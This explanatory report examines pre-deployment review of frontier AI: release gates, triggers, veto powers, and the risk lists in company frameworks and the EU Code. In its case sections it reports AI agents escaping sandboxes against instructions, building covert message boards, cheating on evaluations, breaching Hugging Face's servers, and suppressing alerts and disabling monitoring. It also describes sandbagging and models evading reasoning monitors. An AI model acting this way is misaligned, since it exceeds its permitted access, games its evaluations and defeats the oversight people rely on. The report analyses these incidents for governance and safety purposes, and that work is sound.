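# Pre-deployment review of AI systems: who can block a release, and which risks are checked

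## What a pre-deployment gate is and what it decides

A pre-deployment gate is a point past which an AI system may not go until a named person or body has approved it. The next step may be release to the public, sale to a particular customer, or internal deployment, which means use inside the company that built the system. The approving body may be a committee within that company, a government agency or, for weapons, a military authority. Much of the attention goes to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their day. A single frontier model can write software, explain laboratory methods and operate a computer with little supervision, and its developer cannot foresee everything customers will do with it.

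Several leading developers run their own gates. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, first published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), and Anthropic and Google DeepMind have comparable documents. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) describes how all three companies define capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which they require extra safeguards or a halt. The European Union has added legal duties. In the United States, politicians and company heads were still arguing in late 2026 over how much power the government should have to block a release. Whether a gate prevents harm depends on who can block the release and whether the reviewers checked for the problem that later occurs.

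### The parts of a gate

A gate has seven parts. The examples in the table come from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) because that document contains all seven. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

| Part | Meaning | OpenAI's framework of April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
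| Trigger | The event that starts a review | A plan to release a frontier model; a big advance in agentic systems, even for internal use; a significant change in how customers can use an existing model |
| Risk dimensions | The kinds of harm that reviewers examine separately | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI that speeds up AI research |
| Evidence | The material in front of the reviewers | A report on capabilities and, for a model over a threshold, a report on safeguards |
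| Pass criterion | The standard that the evidence must meet | Safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm |
| Decider | The person or body whose decision counts | Company leadership, on the advice of an internal Safety Advisory Group and under the oversight of a board committee |
| Orders | Approve, approve with conditions, delay or refuse | Deploy; test further; change the conditions of deployment or add safeguards; at the highest threshold, halt development until suitable safeguards exist |
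| Enforcement | The consequence of ignoring an order | Employees can report violations; the company investigates and corrects them |

"Severe harm" here means thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. The pass criterion, "sufficiently minimize", is less precise, so whoever applies it has to judge what counts as sufficient.

Another developer uses numerical thresholds, which *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes. It may release a system that answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry and is dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a benchmark for lying under pressure. Outsiders can check numerical thresholds, and they can also see how lenient the honesty threshold is, since a model that lies in 49 cases out of 100 passes. The developer may still release a model with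 a bad benchmark result if it expects the benefits to outweigh the risks, for instance to trusted parties who would use it for cyber defence. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* objects that the developer should then state the thresholds for that decision too. Without them, the developer can override its published limits by invoking this exception.

Few release decisions are a simple yes or no. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) defines a deployment decision protocol as the procedure that settles "whether, how, and under what conditions" a system becomes available. A developer can change much about how it releases a system and on what conditions, including which customers get access, which features stay off, and how closely staff monitor usage. Some regulators also want the reasoning in writing. It can take the form of a safety case, which is a structured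 argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a given setting.

Company gates and legal gates differ most in how they are enforced. If OpenAI's leadership overrode the company's own framework, the only remedies in that document would be internal to OpenAI. Under the EU AI Act, developers of general-purpose models can follow a voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) or prove compliance some other way, and the European Commission can demand information or access to a model, or order a recall. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) dates those powers from 2 August 2026. A recall happens after release, so it can back up a pre-deployment gate but not replace it. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) grades control over deployment using indicators that include approval or filing duties, arrangements for suspension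 and records of actual intervention. Including those records is sensible because a power to suspend that has never been used may not work.

### Advice, delay, veto and licence

The people at a gate can hold very different powers. An adviser can only recommend against a release. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, for example, sends its recommendations to the company's leadership, which may reject them. A veto is the power to stop or delay a deployment. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has suggested a veto of the weaker kind, which can only delay: developers would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build its successor. He also wants the government to have authority to block unsafe models after independent testing, which would be a full veto. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) summarises both proposals,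 which date from November 2026 and are not law. A licence is a permission without which an act is illegal. For example, a company may not export listed military technology until its government has authorised the transfer.

If a body with a veto does nothing, the release goes ahead, whereas goods that need a licence stay where they are until the licensing office acts. An overworked office can therefore accidentally let things through under a veto or block them under a licence.

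Does it matter much whether reviewers can bind anyone? Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement*, argue that it matters more than anything else about a review. Their subject is the military use of AI research, where they find plenty of ethics statements and impact assessments and almost no authority to stop a transfer. They put the argument into a small model. Responsibility for preventing harm spreads over *n* actors in a chain, each of whom coordinates with the next with probability α, and the share of responsibility that anyone can enforce is

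ρ = αⁿ⁻¹ / n

With the default values of six actors and α = 0.95, ρ is about 0.13. Another equation weighs each institution's gain from restraint against the funding it loses to less scrupulous competitors. Under the default values, the institutions settle at a restraint of 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. The model multiplies ρ, restraint and the thoroughness of the documentation, so even perfect documentation prevents only about 2 percent of the harm.

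With a veto, ρ jumps to 1, but only because Sahoo and colleagues set it to 1. They put the level of restraint in by hand as well. The equations show how quickly unenforced responsibility thins out along a chain, which is worth knowing, and they cannot show that a real veto would work, since they contain no term for a veto-holder who misjudges the danger or answers to the wrong people. (The paper does name capture by hostile actors as a risk.)

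*Final Authority in AI Governance* (2026) concedes that a developer may deserve an emergency veto over catastrophic releases, because the developer can see a jump in capability or signs of misuse that no customer could observe in time. The paper limits this veto to decisions about release and access. It argues that the business deploying the model has the better claim to decide on concrete actions inside that business.

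AI gates are largely modelled on older ones. Before a company can sell a medicine, it must give a regulator trial evidence that the drug is safe and effective for a stated condition. This puts the burden of proof on the company and ties approval to a particular use, though doctors may later prescribe the drug for something else. Research ethics boards took their present American form after the Tuskegee study, in which US health officials left Black men with syphilis untreated for decades. As Sahoo and colleagues describe, researchers need the board's approval to begin a study on people, and the board can halt a study after it starts, but its remit is the risk to participants. Export licensing also takes the customer into account. The applicant must name the technology, the recipient, the end user and the intended use, and wilful violation can bring up to 20 years in prison. *Domestic frontier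 AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes safety cases like those for nuclear power plants and, eventually, regulators who approve large training runs in advance, as they now approve rocket launches.

### Four sources of harm

Medicine regulators, ethics boards and export officials examine different things. Choosing what to examine is harder for AI, because the harm a system does depends on the model's capability, its propensities, its safeguards, and who uses it and for what.

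Capability is what a model can do when someone tries hard to get it to perform. Before a release, OpenAI tests a version that hardly ever refuses, using the best supporting software available, to estimate what a determined attacker could get from the model. OpenAI treats the result as a lower bound because people may find better techniques later.

Propensity is what a model tends to do unprompted or under pressure, as distinct from what it can do. According to a note by the law firm BCLP, the appendix to the EU Code lists offensive cyber skill and the ability to evade human oversight among capabilities, and lawlessness, unreliable performance and misalignment with human intent among propensities. A propensity can also make a capability score too low, because some models may do worse in a safety test than they would in real conditions, which researchers call sandbagging.

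Safeguards are measures that limit harm from a capable model, such as training it to refuse dangerous requests, filtering its inputs and outputs with classifiers, limiting access, and monitoring. Whoever decides on a release ought to care about the residual risk, which is the risk that remains once safeguards are in place. OpenAI separates safeguards against malicious users, such as refusal training and customer vetting, from safeguards against a misaligned model, which is one that causes harm on its own. For the second kind, it looks to human and AI oversight, restricted permissions, and evidence that the model follows instructions.

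The last source of risk is who uses the system and what they use it for. A code assistant that is harmless in a school project is dangerous when an extortion gang uses it.

These four are connected. If a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), customers can run it on their own machines, where the developer can't monitor it, and can train away its refusals. Recital 110 of the EU AI Act, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, also links these factors. It ties risk to a model's capabilities and reach, as well as to misuse, reliability, autonomy, access to tools, the manner of release and the potential to remove guardrails. Amodei (2026) says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that whether someone can misuse a model for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on the safeguards and how developers test them, while whether people lose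 control of it depends on how carefully developers train it, how well they can see inside it, and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong.

Reviewers may examine one source of risk and miss others. In a capability-based review, they ask what a model can do, regardless of who uses it. In end-use screening, they ask who will receive a system and what the recipient will do with it. In a use-based review, they start from one application, such as sorting job applicants, and ask what could go wrong there. The EU Code is broader than most. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that developers must consider not only capabilities but also propensities and "affordances", roughly what a model's surroundings allow it to do.

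*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* argues that company frameworks and compute thresholds set out what developers should do as capability rises but do little to settle who downstream may have that capability. This is mostly right, although OpenAI's framework lists "trust-based access", meaning release only to users who are unlikely to do harm, as a possible safeguard. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that a rule aimed only at the model misses some capability and risk, because both now come partly from the software around the model and the computing power behind it. They propose regulating the large developers as companies.

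### One code-writing model, three reviews

Take an imaginary model that writes and runs code. A contractor wants to buy access to it in order to maintain the software of a group of hospitals. Four things are true of this sale, though no one person knows them all:

- The model can find unknown flaws in well-protected software and write programs that exploit them.
- The hospitals plan to install its changes without having a person read them first.
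- The contractor's owner also supplies a foreign military intelligence service.
- When the model cannot get its code to pass a check, it sometimes alters the check.

Suppose the sale is reviewed with a capability test. The testers give the model strong tools, remove its refusals and have it attack protected systems. Under OpenAI's 2025 thresholds, one way a model can rate "High" in cybersecurity is by automating the discovery and exploitation of operationally relevant flaws. It is "Critical" if it can develop working attacks on unknown flaws of every severity, in many hardened real-world systems, without human help. The testers would find that the model can write exploits. They would learn nothing about the hospitals or the contractor's owner, because the score doesn't depend on who buys the model. They would also learn little about the refusals in the version on sale, because they removed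 them for the test. The altered checks might be found in the logs, if anyone read them for that purpose.

A use-based review starts with how the hospitals use the model. Reviewers would ask which systems it can change, what a faulty change would do to a patient, and who reads the code. They would find that nobody reads it, and could require a human reader as a condition of approval. If they tried the model on samples of the real work, they might also catch it altering checks. They would have little reason to test it on breaking into other people's systems, and would probably not look into who owns a contractor when reviewing patient safety.

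An end-use check on the buyer would reveal the intelligence connection if the ownership records were accurate, and an official could then refuse the sale. If the contractor had a different owner, the same official would approve the sale, even though the exploit-writing, the missing reader and the altered checks would all remain.

Companies combine these reviews. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* that its model Astra met the Critical threshold in cybersecurity and therefore needed stronger safeguards. Two months later it gave the same rating to GPT-6 Cyber, a model for finding and exploiting security flaws. OpenAI says researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to develop working exploits for 948 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that OpenAI released it only to vetted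 customers, for authorised security work. OpenAI therefore applied a capability test, a check on the buyer and a limit on use to the same model.

Vetting customers cannot prevent harm that a model causes before it has customers. In July 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes the changes that followed. The company now monitors all internal deployments that use tools, and it requires one safety review before a model moves from research to internal deployment and another before public release.

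## What triggers a review and what happens before one

OpenAI never meant to release the model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face in July 2026, so a rule requiring review before release would not have applied to it. A review's value depends partly on which event triggers it and how much the model can already do by then.

### Triggers and their gaps

The simplest trigger is a plan to release a new model, because a company knows when it is about to launch one. But this trigger doesn't cover models a company keeps for its own research, or older models that have become more dangerous because someone connected them to better tools.

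A measured jump in capability can start a review at any time. OpenAI requires safeguards before it deploys a model rated High. For a model rated Critical, it requires them during development, whether or not it plans a release. US Executive Order 14409 also uses a capability trigger, a classified threshold for cyber skill. In September 2026 OpenAI asked Congress for national safety requirements based on capability, according to The Star's *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026). Capability triggers depend on somebody running the right test, but a model can pass a threshold between tests or become dangerous in a way that no test measures.

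Legislators have often preferred to set thresholds by training compute, which a developer can work out in advance. The EU applies its strictest duties for general-purpose models to those trained with more than 10²⁵ operations (single calculations such as additions or multiplications). The threshold in California's SB 53 is 10²⁶, so a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations exceeds only the EU threshold. Passing either threshold brings legal duties but does not in itself stop a release.

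Training compute is a rough guide to danger. Better training methods get more capability out of the same number of operations, and a count of training operations leaves out the computing a finished model does while working on a task. This omission matters because, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the July attack came mainly from agents (copies of a model that act on their own, using tools) that used an extremely large amount of reasoning for their tasks.

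A sensitive use can also trigger a review. The EU AI Act, for example, sets extra requirements for systems used in hiring, credit scoring and policing. A use-based trigger covers small and old models that no compute threshold would reach. It works badly for general-purpose models, because the developer may not know how customers use them, and it does little about harm from tests that serve no customer.

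Material updates to a model can also trigger a review. OpenAI's framework covers only significant changes, so somebody has to decide which changes are significant. The April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which made the model flatter its users, changed a product that millions of people already had. A developer can also make a series of small changes, none of which seems to need a review, and end up with a very different model.

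Companies usually combine triggers. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares three company policies and finds that they typically call for evaluations during training, before deployment and after it, with conditions for halting if safeguards fall short. (METR is a non-profit organisation that tests AI models.)

### Where a gate can stand

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) defines deployment as releasing a system to certain users or applying it to certain real-world tasks, and notes that there are many degrees of deployment. A review can be required before any of the following steps.

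| Stage | Who has the model | What the developer can take back |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Researchers; the model practises in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers | The developer can stop the run, return to an earlier saved version or lock the model away |
| Evaluation | Testers, often with safeguards switched off | The developer can stop the test, but not undo damage to other people's systems |
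| Internal deployment | Employees | The developer can withdraw access, but not recall what the model has already sent out |
| Limited release | Selected customers or regions | The developer can end access; customers keep what the model produced |
| Public release through the developer's servers | Anyone with an account | The developer can withdraw the model or restore an older one, with the same limit on a larger scale |
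| Publication of weights | Anyone who downloads them | Almost nothing, because copies run on other people's machines |

Publishing weights is the only step a developer can't reverse at all, so the case for strict review before release is strongest there. A limited release looks harmless by comparison, and companies can be tempted to treat it as a trial rather than a release. Microsoft did this when it tested GPT-4 in India before a joint safety board had approved it.

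The rules are weakest for internal deployment. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written with the Californian and European laws in mind, covers externally deployed models. It covers internal ones only "in some cases", for the risk that a model circumvents oversight. Yet an internal model may have access to more systems than a customer's chatbot does. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that OpenAI's employees can give models access to the wider internet, Slack, code repositories and internal infrastructure. In early October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that internally deployed agents had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

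### Three cases of harm before release

In the spring of 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. The model could work alone for very long periods. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published on 20 July, reports that when employees began to use the model, it often kept trying after it ran into a restriction, whereas earlier models had mostly given up. The company's pre-deployment tests had not shown this behavior.

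One of the tasks was a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The model had instructions to report its results only on Slack, but the contest's instructions were to post them publicly on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The model spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox and then posted on GitHub. OpenAI closed the post quickly, but other contestants had already seen the method, so pausing the model could not undo the disclosure. Six later record entries cite the method, including one by Anthropic's Opus 4.7, which another company was testing on the same contest.

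OpenAI did pause it. The company turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to retain its instructions during long tasks, and added a monitor that follows a whole session and can interrupt it. It then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. That rating seems generous for one of them, a command to kill every process the model had permission to kill, which did no harm only because it timed out. Still, the pause worked roughly as a gate should, because few people had access, the company was watching, and it restored limited access only after more testing.

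The Hugging Face attack began in a less protected part of OpenAI. In May and June the company trained several research models by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at practice tasks. Agents found ways to leave messages for one another and to reach the internet, though OpenAI had enabled neither in many of the training environments. An internal team noticed some of this in late May. The leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know how significant it was. Staff repaired the affected service, and cybersecurity tests resumed.

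Within days the agents had rebuilt their message board. Some of them then broke into Hugging Face to look for solutions to their test exercises, ran their own code on dozens of its servers and obtained limited private data. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI says the alert that led its own investigators to the agents came on 19 July.

OpenAI runs these tests before a release review to learn what its models can do and which safeguards a release will need, so the tests ran without the safeguards used in its public products. Of the 898 exercises, 198 had never been answered correctly by any OpenAI model, and 93 percent of the exercises that the agents discussed were among those 198. Most of the agents had already obtained the answer they needed by cheating, but they carried on because they believed that the scorer would also check how they had found it. OpenAI's version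 of the scorer had no such check, so the break-in did not raise their scores.

Ordinary safeguards might have prevented the breach. OpenAI later found that a model's tendency to attack infrastructure during these exercises could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with ChatGPT's instructions and supporting software. The company also estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach, but it improved that monitoring using what it learned from the incident, so the estimate is probably too favorable. The hundredfold drop is more useful evidence. It also shows why testing is one of the most dangerous times to run a model, since testers remove these safeguards.

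Outsiders have checked part of this account. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent a total of six days at OpenAI for METR and report their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. In a summary of the investigation, Greenblatt (2026) writes that about 1,200 agents were on the message board, and that they had a cheat for the whole set of exercises within four hours and then spent days trying to get the scorer to accept it. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked the investigators to look only at 7 to 13 July. That excludes the missed warnings of May and June, which Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) draws from OpenAI's own technical report. The public therefore depends largely on OpenAI's own account of the period when a gate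 could have prevented the attack.

California's attorney general disputes parts of that account. The state's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November 2026, argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous. It also says that OpenAI claims to have learned from Hugging Face that it had lost control, whereas OpenAI's August post says that the company learned this from its own alert and then notified Hugging Face. No court has ruled on the allegations. OpenAI's spokesman told the Associated Press that the suit appears to single the company out for a challenge that every major AI lab has identified.

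He has a point about the other labs. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic said it had found evidence that its own models had breached real systems during evaluations, Free Press Journal reports. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) adds that the tests, which were meant to be exercises, were misconfigured and that some dated back to April. Anthropic disclosed the breaches at the end of July, months after the earliest of these tests. The similar mistakes at two rival companies suggest that a release gate at either one would have come too late.

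### Paused runs and safety cases for training

The attack and the growing cyber skill of Astra, the model OpenAI was preparing for release, led the company to apply its controls at earlier stages. It stopped research work in which models could run code or use tools with internet access, then let workloads resume one at a time. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the company also paused reinforcement learning on models intended for release for two weeks and held back its largest planned run. On 7 August it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*. The capability trigger for this pause was a finding that Astra might be Critical in cybersecurity, and OpenAI did not firmly conclude that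 it was until 1 September.

OpenAI also introduced a mandatory alignment evaluation within the company, which Astra had to pass before more employees could use it. For the most severe alerts, staff must now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Help Net Security reports that the monitoring adds an estimated 20 percent to the computing cost of whatever it covers.

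The new controls soon failed to contain a research model in training, which used a configuration error to get limited internet access on 20 September. Monitoring detected the access, but an automatic mechanism for stopping the run did not work, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment*. OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, until 1 October, 凤凰网's *OpenAI自曝模型突破网络限制，最强AI停训11天并升级安全防护* (2026) reports.

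During that halt, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September, proposed that developers should have to produce "structured safety documentation" before they continue any frontier reinforcement-learning run. Ideally this would be a full safety case, but OpenAI calls that an aspiration and doubts that such a case can yet be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

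The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* summarises what such a case should contain. Developers should avoid rewarding models for cheating, keep tamper-proof records of agents' actions, and test their own sandboxes for holes by attacking them with partly trained versions of the model. They should also track whether models recognise that they are being tested, and set levels at which a run must stop. An alarm should pause a run automatically. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning and leave internal and external deployment to other rules.

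By November, OpenAI had made part of this compulsory internally. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that every research job in which a model acts as an agent must now have an approved safety case. A central system called Control Room checks whether each job may continue and can cut off its output within 35 seconds. If Control Room fails, all jobs lose access to the model.

### Predicted and measured capability

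A safety case normally concerns something that already exists. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) ties it to the deployment of a system, which doesn't exist before the training run. Critics can fairly object that a review before training must rely on predicted capability, and that predictions about AI are poor. Reviewers would block harmless runs if they were too cautious and approve dangerous ones if they were too confident.

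*A brief assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* supports the objection with research in which in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt, emerged fully over a fivefold increase in compute. The assessment infers that a model's risks could change over a threefold increase or less.

How much a developer has to predict depends on how often it tests. OpenAI's first framework called for tests at least at every doubling of effective compute, which is compute adjusted for better methods, according to a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*. Anthropic at the time tested at every fourfold increase. If a dangerous ability emerges while compute grows by a factor *k*, and the developer tests each time compute grows by a factor *g*, the number of tests that are certain to fall within that stretch is

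log *k* / log *g*, rounded down

If an ability emerges over a fivefold increase, testing at every doubling guarantees two tests while it emerges, and testing at every fourfold increase guarantees one. If it emerges over a threefold increase, testing at every doubling guarantees only one test, and testing at every fourfold increase guarantees none. A developer testing at every fourfold increase could then get a clean result before the ability appears and not test again until it has fully emerged. Even a well-timed test helps only if it can detect a partly formed ability.

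The reply to the objection is that training happens in steps. OpenAI's proposal concerns *continuing* a run, and at each step the developer can test the current version, so it needs to predict only as far as the next test. The Hugging Face case supports this. When OpenAI reviewed a training run that had contributed to the model, it found that complex cheating and unauthorised messages between agents had both increased during the run. A monitor for these behaviours could have detected the increase without a forecast, and someone with the authority to stop the run could then have done so.

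A training gate can also be based on containment, with reviewers asking whether the model could get out or do damage if it turned out to be more capable than expected. This avoids some guesswork, but not all, because the containment has to hold against a model stronger than the ones that tested it. OpenAI admits that it can't guarantee this, according to 凤凰网, and the escape of 20 September came after weeks of work on that same containment.

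The objection is therefore strong against a single approval before training starts, but much weaker against repeated checks during the run. A forecast or compute threshold is good enough to decide when checks should begin and how tight the containment should be. Permission to continue training should depend on measurements, preferably not only the developer's own. OpenAI has agreed to let METR assess alignment and monitoring in its largest reinforcement-learning run. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes deep access for the outside assessors and planned reports, but mentions no power to stop the run.

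## Which risks the reviews screen

Reviewers work through a list of risks that a company or regulator chose beforehand. The lists for frontier models are short. All of them include biological and chemical weapons, and nearly all include cyberattacks, but none has a separate category for discrimination.

### The lists compared

The table below includes two OpenAI documents. OpenAI uses the older one, the Preparedness Framework, for its own decisions. In May 2026 it published the other, the Frontier Governance Framework, to explain how it meets Californian and European law. OpenAI calls the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach (OpenAI, 2026), and still used that framework's thresholds when it rated Astra in September. The Anthropic row comes from version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July.

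Developers revise these documents often. Anthropic issued five versions between February and July 2026, so each row gives the date of the version it describes. The rows for Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Microsoft are based on 2025 versions, which those companies may have since changed.

"Block" means the developer commits not to release a model over the threshold until it has reduced the risk enough. "Conditional" means the developer plans safeguards but commits to a delay only in certain circumstances. "Tracked" means the developer studies the risk but has no settled threshold that would stop a release.

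| Framework | Biological and chemical weapons | Cyberattack | AI research automation | Loss of control | Manipulation | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Block | Block | Block | Tracked | None; dropped in 2025 | Nuclear and radiological weapons: tracked |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 | Block | Block | Block, under loss of control | Tracked; tiers are exploratory | Tracked; no tiers | Nuclear and radiological weapons: tracked |
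| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy, July 2026 | Conditional | None | Conditional | Conditional | None | Automated research in fields such as energy and weapons: named, not yet evaluated |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework, September 2025 | Block | Block | Block | Tracked; approach is exploratory | Block; added in 2025 | None |
| Meta, Frontier AI Framework, February 2025 | Block | Block | None | None | None | Large-scale fraud, under cyberattack |
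| xAI, Risk Management Framework, August 2025 | Block, with exceptions | Tracked | None | Block on an honesty score, with exceptions | None | None |
| Microsoft, Frontier Governance Framework, February 2025 | Block | Block | Block, under "advanced autonomy" | Partly, under "advanced autonomy" | None | A separate process covers sensitive uses |
| EU Code of Practice, July 2025 | Block | Block | A possible source of other risks | Block | Block | Further risks to health, safety, rights or society, if the developer identifies them |

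In every company row, the company itself judges whether it has reduced the risk enough. (Governments draw up different lists: the US federal review covers only cyber skill, and China tests the content that a model produces.)

Anthropic commits to delaying a model in two situations, both involving models that cross its threshold for automated research. It will delay if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead. It will also delay if all competitors with such models can make strong arguments that they have contained catastrophic risk and Anthropic can't yet do the same. Otherwise, it says only that it would "strongly consider" a pause. If a model crosses only a biological threshold, Anthropic applies safeguards but doesn't promise to delay it.

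Anthropic's reason is that the danger depends on what every developer does. If careful companies stop while others continue, the companies with the weakest protections set the pace. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an assessment by the research institute GovAI, argues that honesty about the limits on what one company can do is better than commitments it would not keep, but warns that competitors may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Anthropic's argument is coherent, but it makes the decision to block a release depend on facts about rivals that the company admits it often won't know.

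Anthropic's scaling policy also has no threshold for cyberattack, the category in which OpenAI first rated a model Critical. Anthropic can still assess cyber risk in the reports it publishes every three to six months, and its usage policy forbids some uses that the scaling policy doesn't cover.

### From threat scenario to required safeguard

To add a type of risk to its framework, a developer needs a threat scenario, a threshold, a test and a required safeguard, all of which exist for biological weapons.

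A threat scenario describes who would do the harm and what currently stops them. In one of Anthropic's scenarios, the attacker has roughly an undergraduate science education and wants to make a known weapon, but lacks the skill. In another, a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities wants to make a new weapon that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19. Such a team would normally have to recruit one of a few hundred world-leading specialists.

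A model crosses the threshold when it removes that obstacle. For new weapons, Anthropic sets the threshold at a model that can replace the specialist throughout the whole process, from design to dissemination. For known weapons, OpenAI sets it at a model that gives novices meaningful help they could not have got from the tools available in 2021.

The fixed date matters because a developer that kept moving the baseline forward might never find a dangerous model. Suppose each new model raises a novice's chance of success by two percentage points over the model before it. No model would look alarming compared with its predecessor, but the fifth would raise the chance ten points above its 2021 level. Anthropic's threshold for new weapons also uses a fixed baseline, the best AI models of 2023.

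Developers cannot let novices build a weapon to test whether a model helps them, so they use substitutes, such as questions about laboratory problems. OpenAI decides in advance which scores suggest that a model may have reached a capability threshold. A low score can help rule out the capability. After a high score, which does not prove that the model has the capability, OpenAI turns to specialists and outside testers.

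Safeguards have to fit the attacker in the scenario. To stop novices, Anthropic uses classifiers that block dangerous exchanges, gives trusted researchers exemptions, and pays people to find jailbreaks, ways of getting round a model's restrictions. A well-funded team could steal the model instead, so Anthropic recommends that the industry protect model weights to roughly the fourth of five security levels defined by RAND, a research organisation. Anthropic's own plan for this threshold is less demanding, with protections at least as strong as its current ones applied to more kinds of use.

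AI research automation is much harder to define. Under Anthropic's policy, a model crosses the threshold if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which Anthropic takes to mean within a factor of five. The threshold also counts as crossed if AI progress doubles its pace and automation is plausibly a substantial cause. Anthropic gives an example of what doubling means. Suppose that in a normal year computing power triples and algorithms become three times as efficient:

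normal year: 3 × 3 = 9

year at double pace: 9 × 9 = 81

At double pace, a developer makes two years of progress in one. The yearly gains multiply, so if one year normally brings a ninefold gain, the faster year brings an 81-fold gain rather than an 18-fold one. Anthropic compares the pace with the fastest it has seen over at least three model generations without much help from AI.

In July 2026 Anthropic specified that the threshold would not count as crossed if AI tools made research dramatically faster than it would otherwise have been but overall progress stayed constant or slowed. Anthropic reasons that whatever was holding progress back might continue to do so. That makes sense for a threshold meant to catch runaway acceleration, but it also means Anthropic could hand most of its research to AI without crossing the threshold, provided the models could not yet replace all of its researchers.

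OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework includes scenarios for manipulation, such as election interference and influence operations, but no tiers, so no test result can put a model over a limit. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and expects to rely mainly on monitoring after release.

OpenAI divides loss of control into tiers, though it calls most of them exploratory too. In the middle tier, a model can reliably evade several kinds of monitoring, including checks on its written reasoning. In the top tier, monitoring can no longer rule out that the model is evading human control. The tiers are based on what a model is able to do and don't limit how often it may try to get around its restrictions. After the summer of 2026, that looks like a serious gap, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face had left their sandbox without anyone asking them to.

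### Why the lists look alike

OpenAI's 2025 framework covers a capability only if its danger is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or irreversible, and it must meet all five criteria, according to The Decoder. Biological weapons fit well because an outbreak could kill thousands and couldn't be undone, and testers can at least roughly measure how much a model would help someone make them.

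The nuclear risk is even more severe, but harder to measure. OpenAI points out that it can't fully study the threat because much of the relevant knowledge is classified, and that an attacker would also need fissile material and specialised equipment. In March 2025, Anthropic added a threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons development by state programmes, but its July 2026 thresholds name only chemical and biological weapons.

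Companies disagree about what counts as severe harm. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets the threshold at thousands of casualties, whereas its Frontier Governance Framework includes single incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Anthropic defines it as existential threats or the "fundamental destabilization of global systems". The lowest of these thresholds applies to single incidents, so it would not cover a chatbot that contributed to 60 separate suicides over two years.

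Ease of testing probably also affects which risks the reviews screen. A company can test how well a model answers questions about viruses before releasing it. To find out whether the model is unfair to job applicants, or whether lonely people come to depend on it, testers need to know much more about how people will use it.

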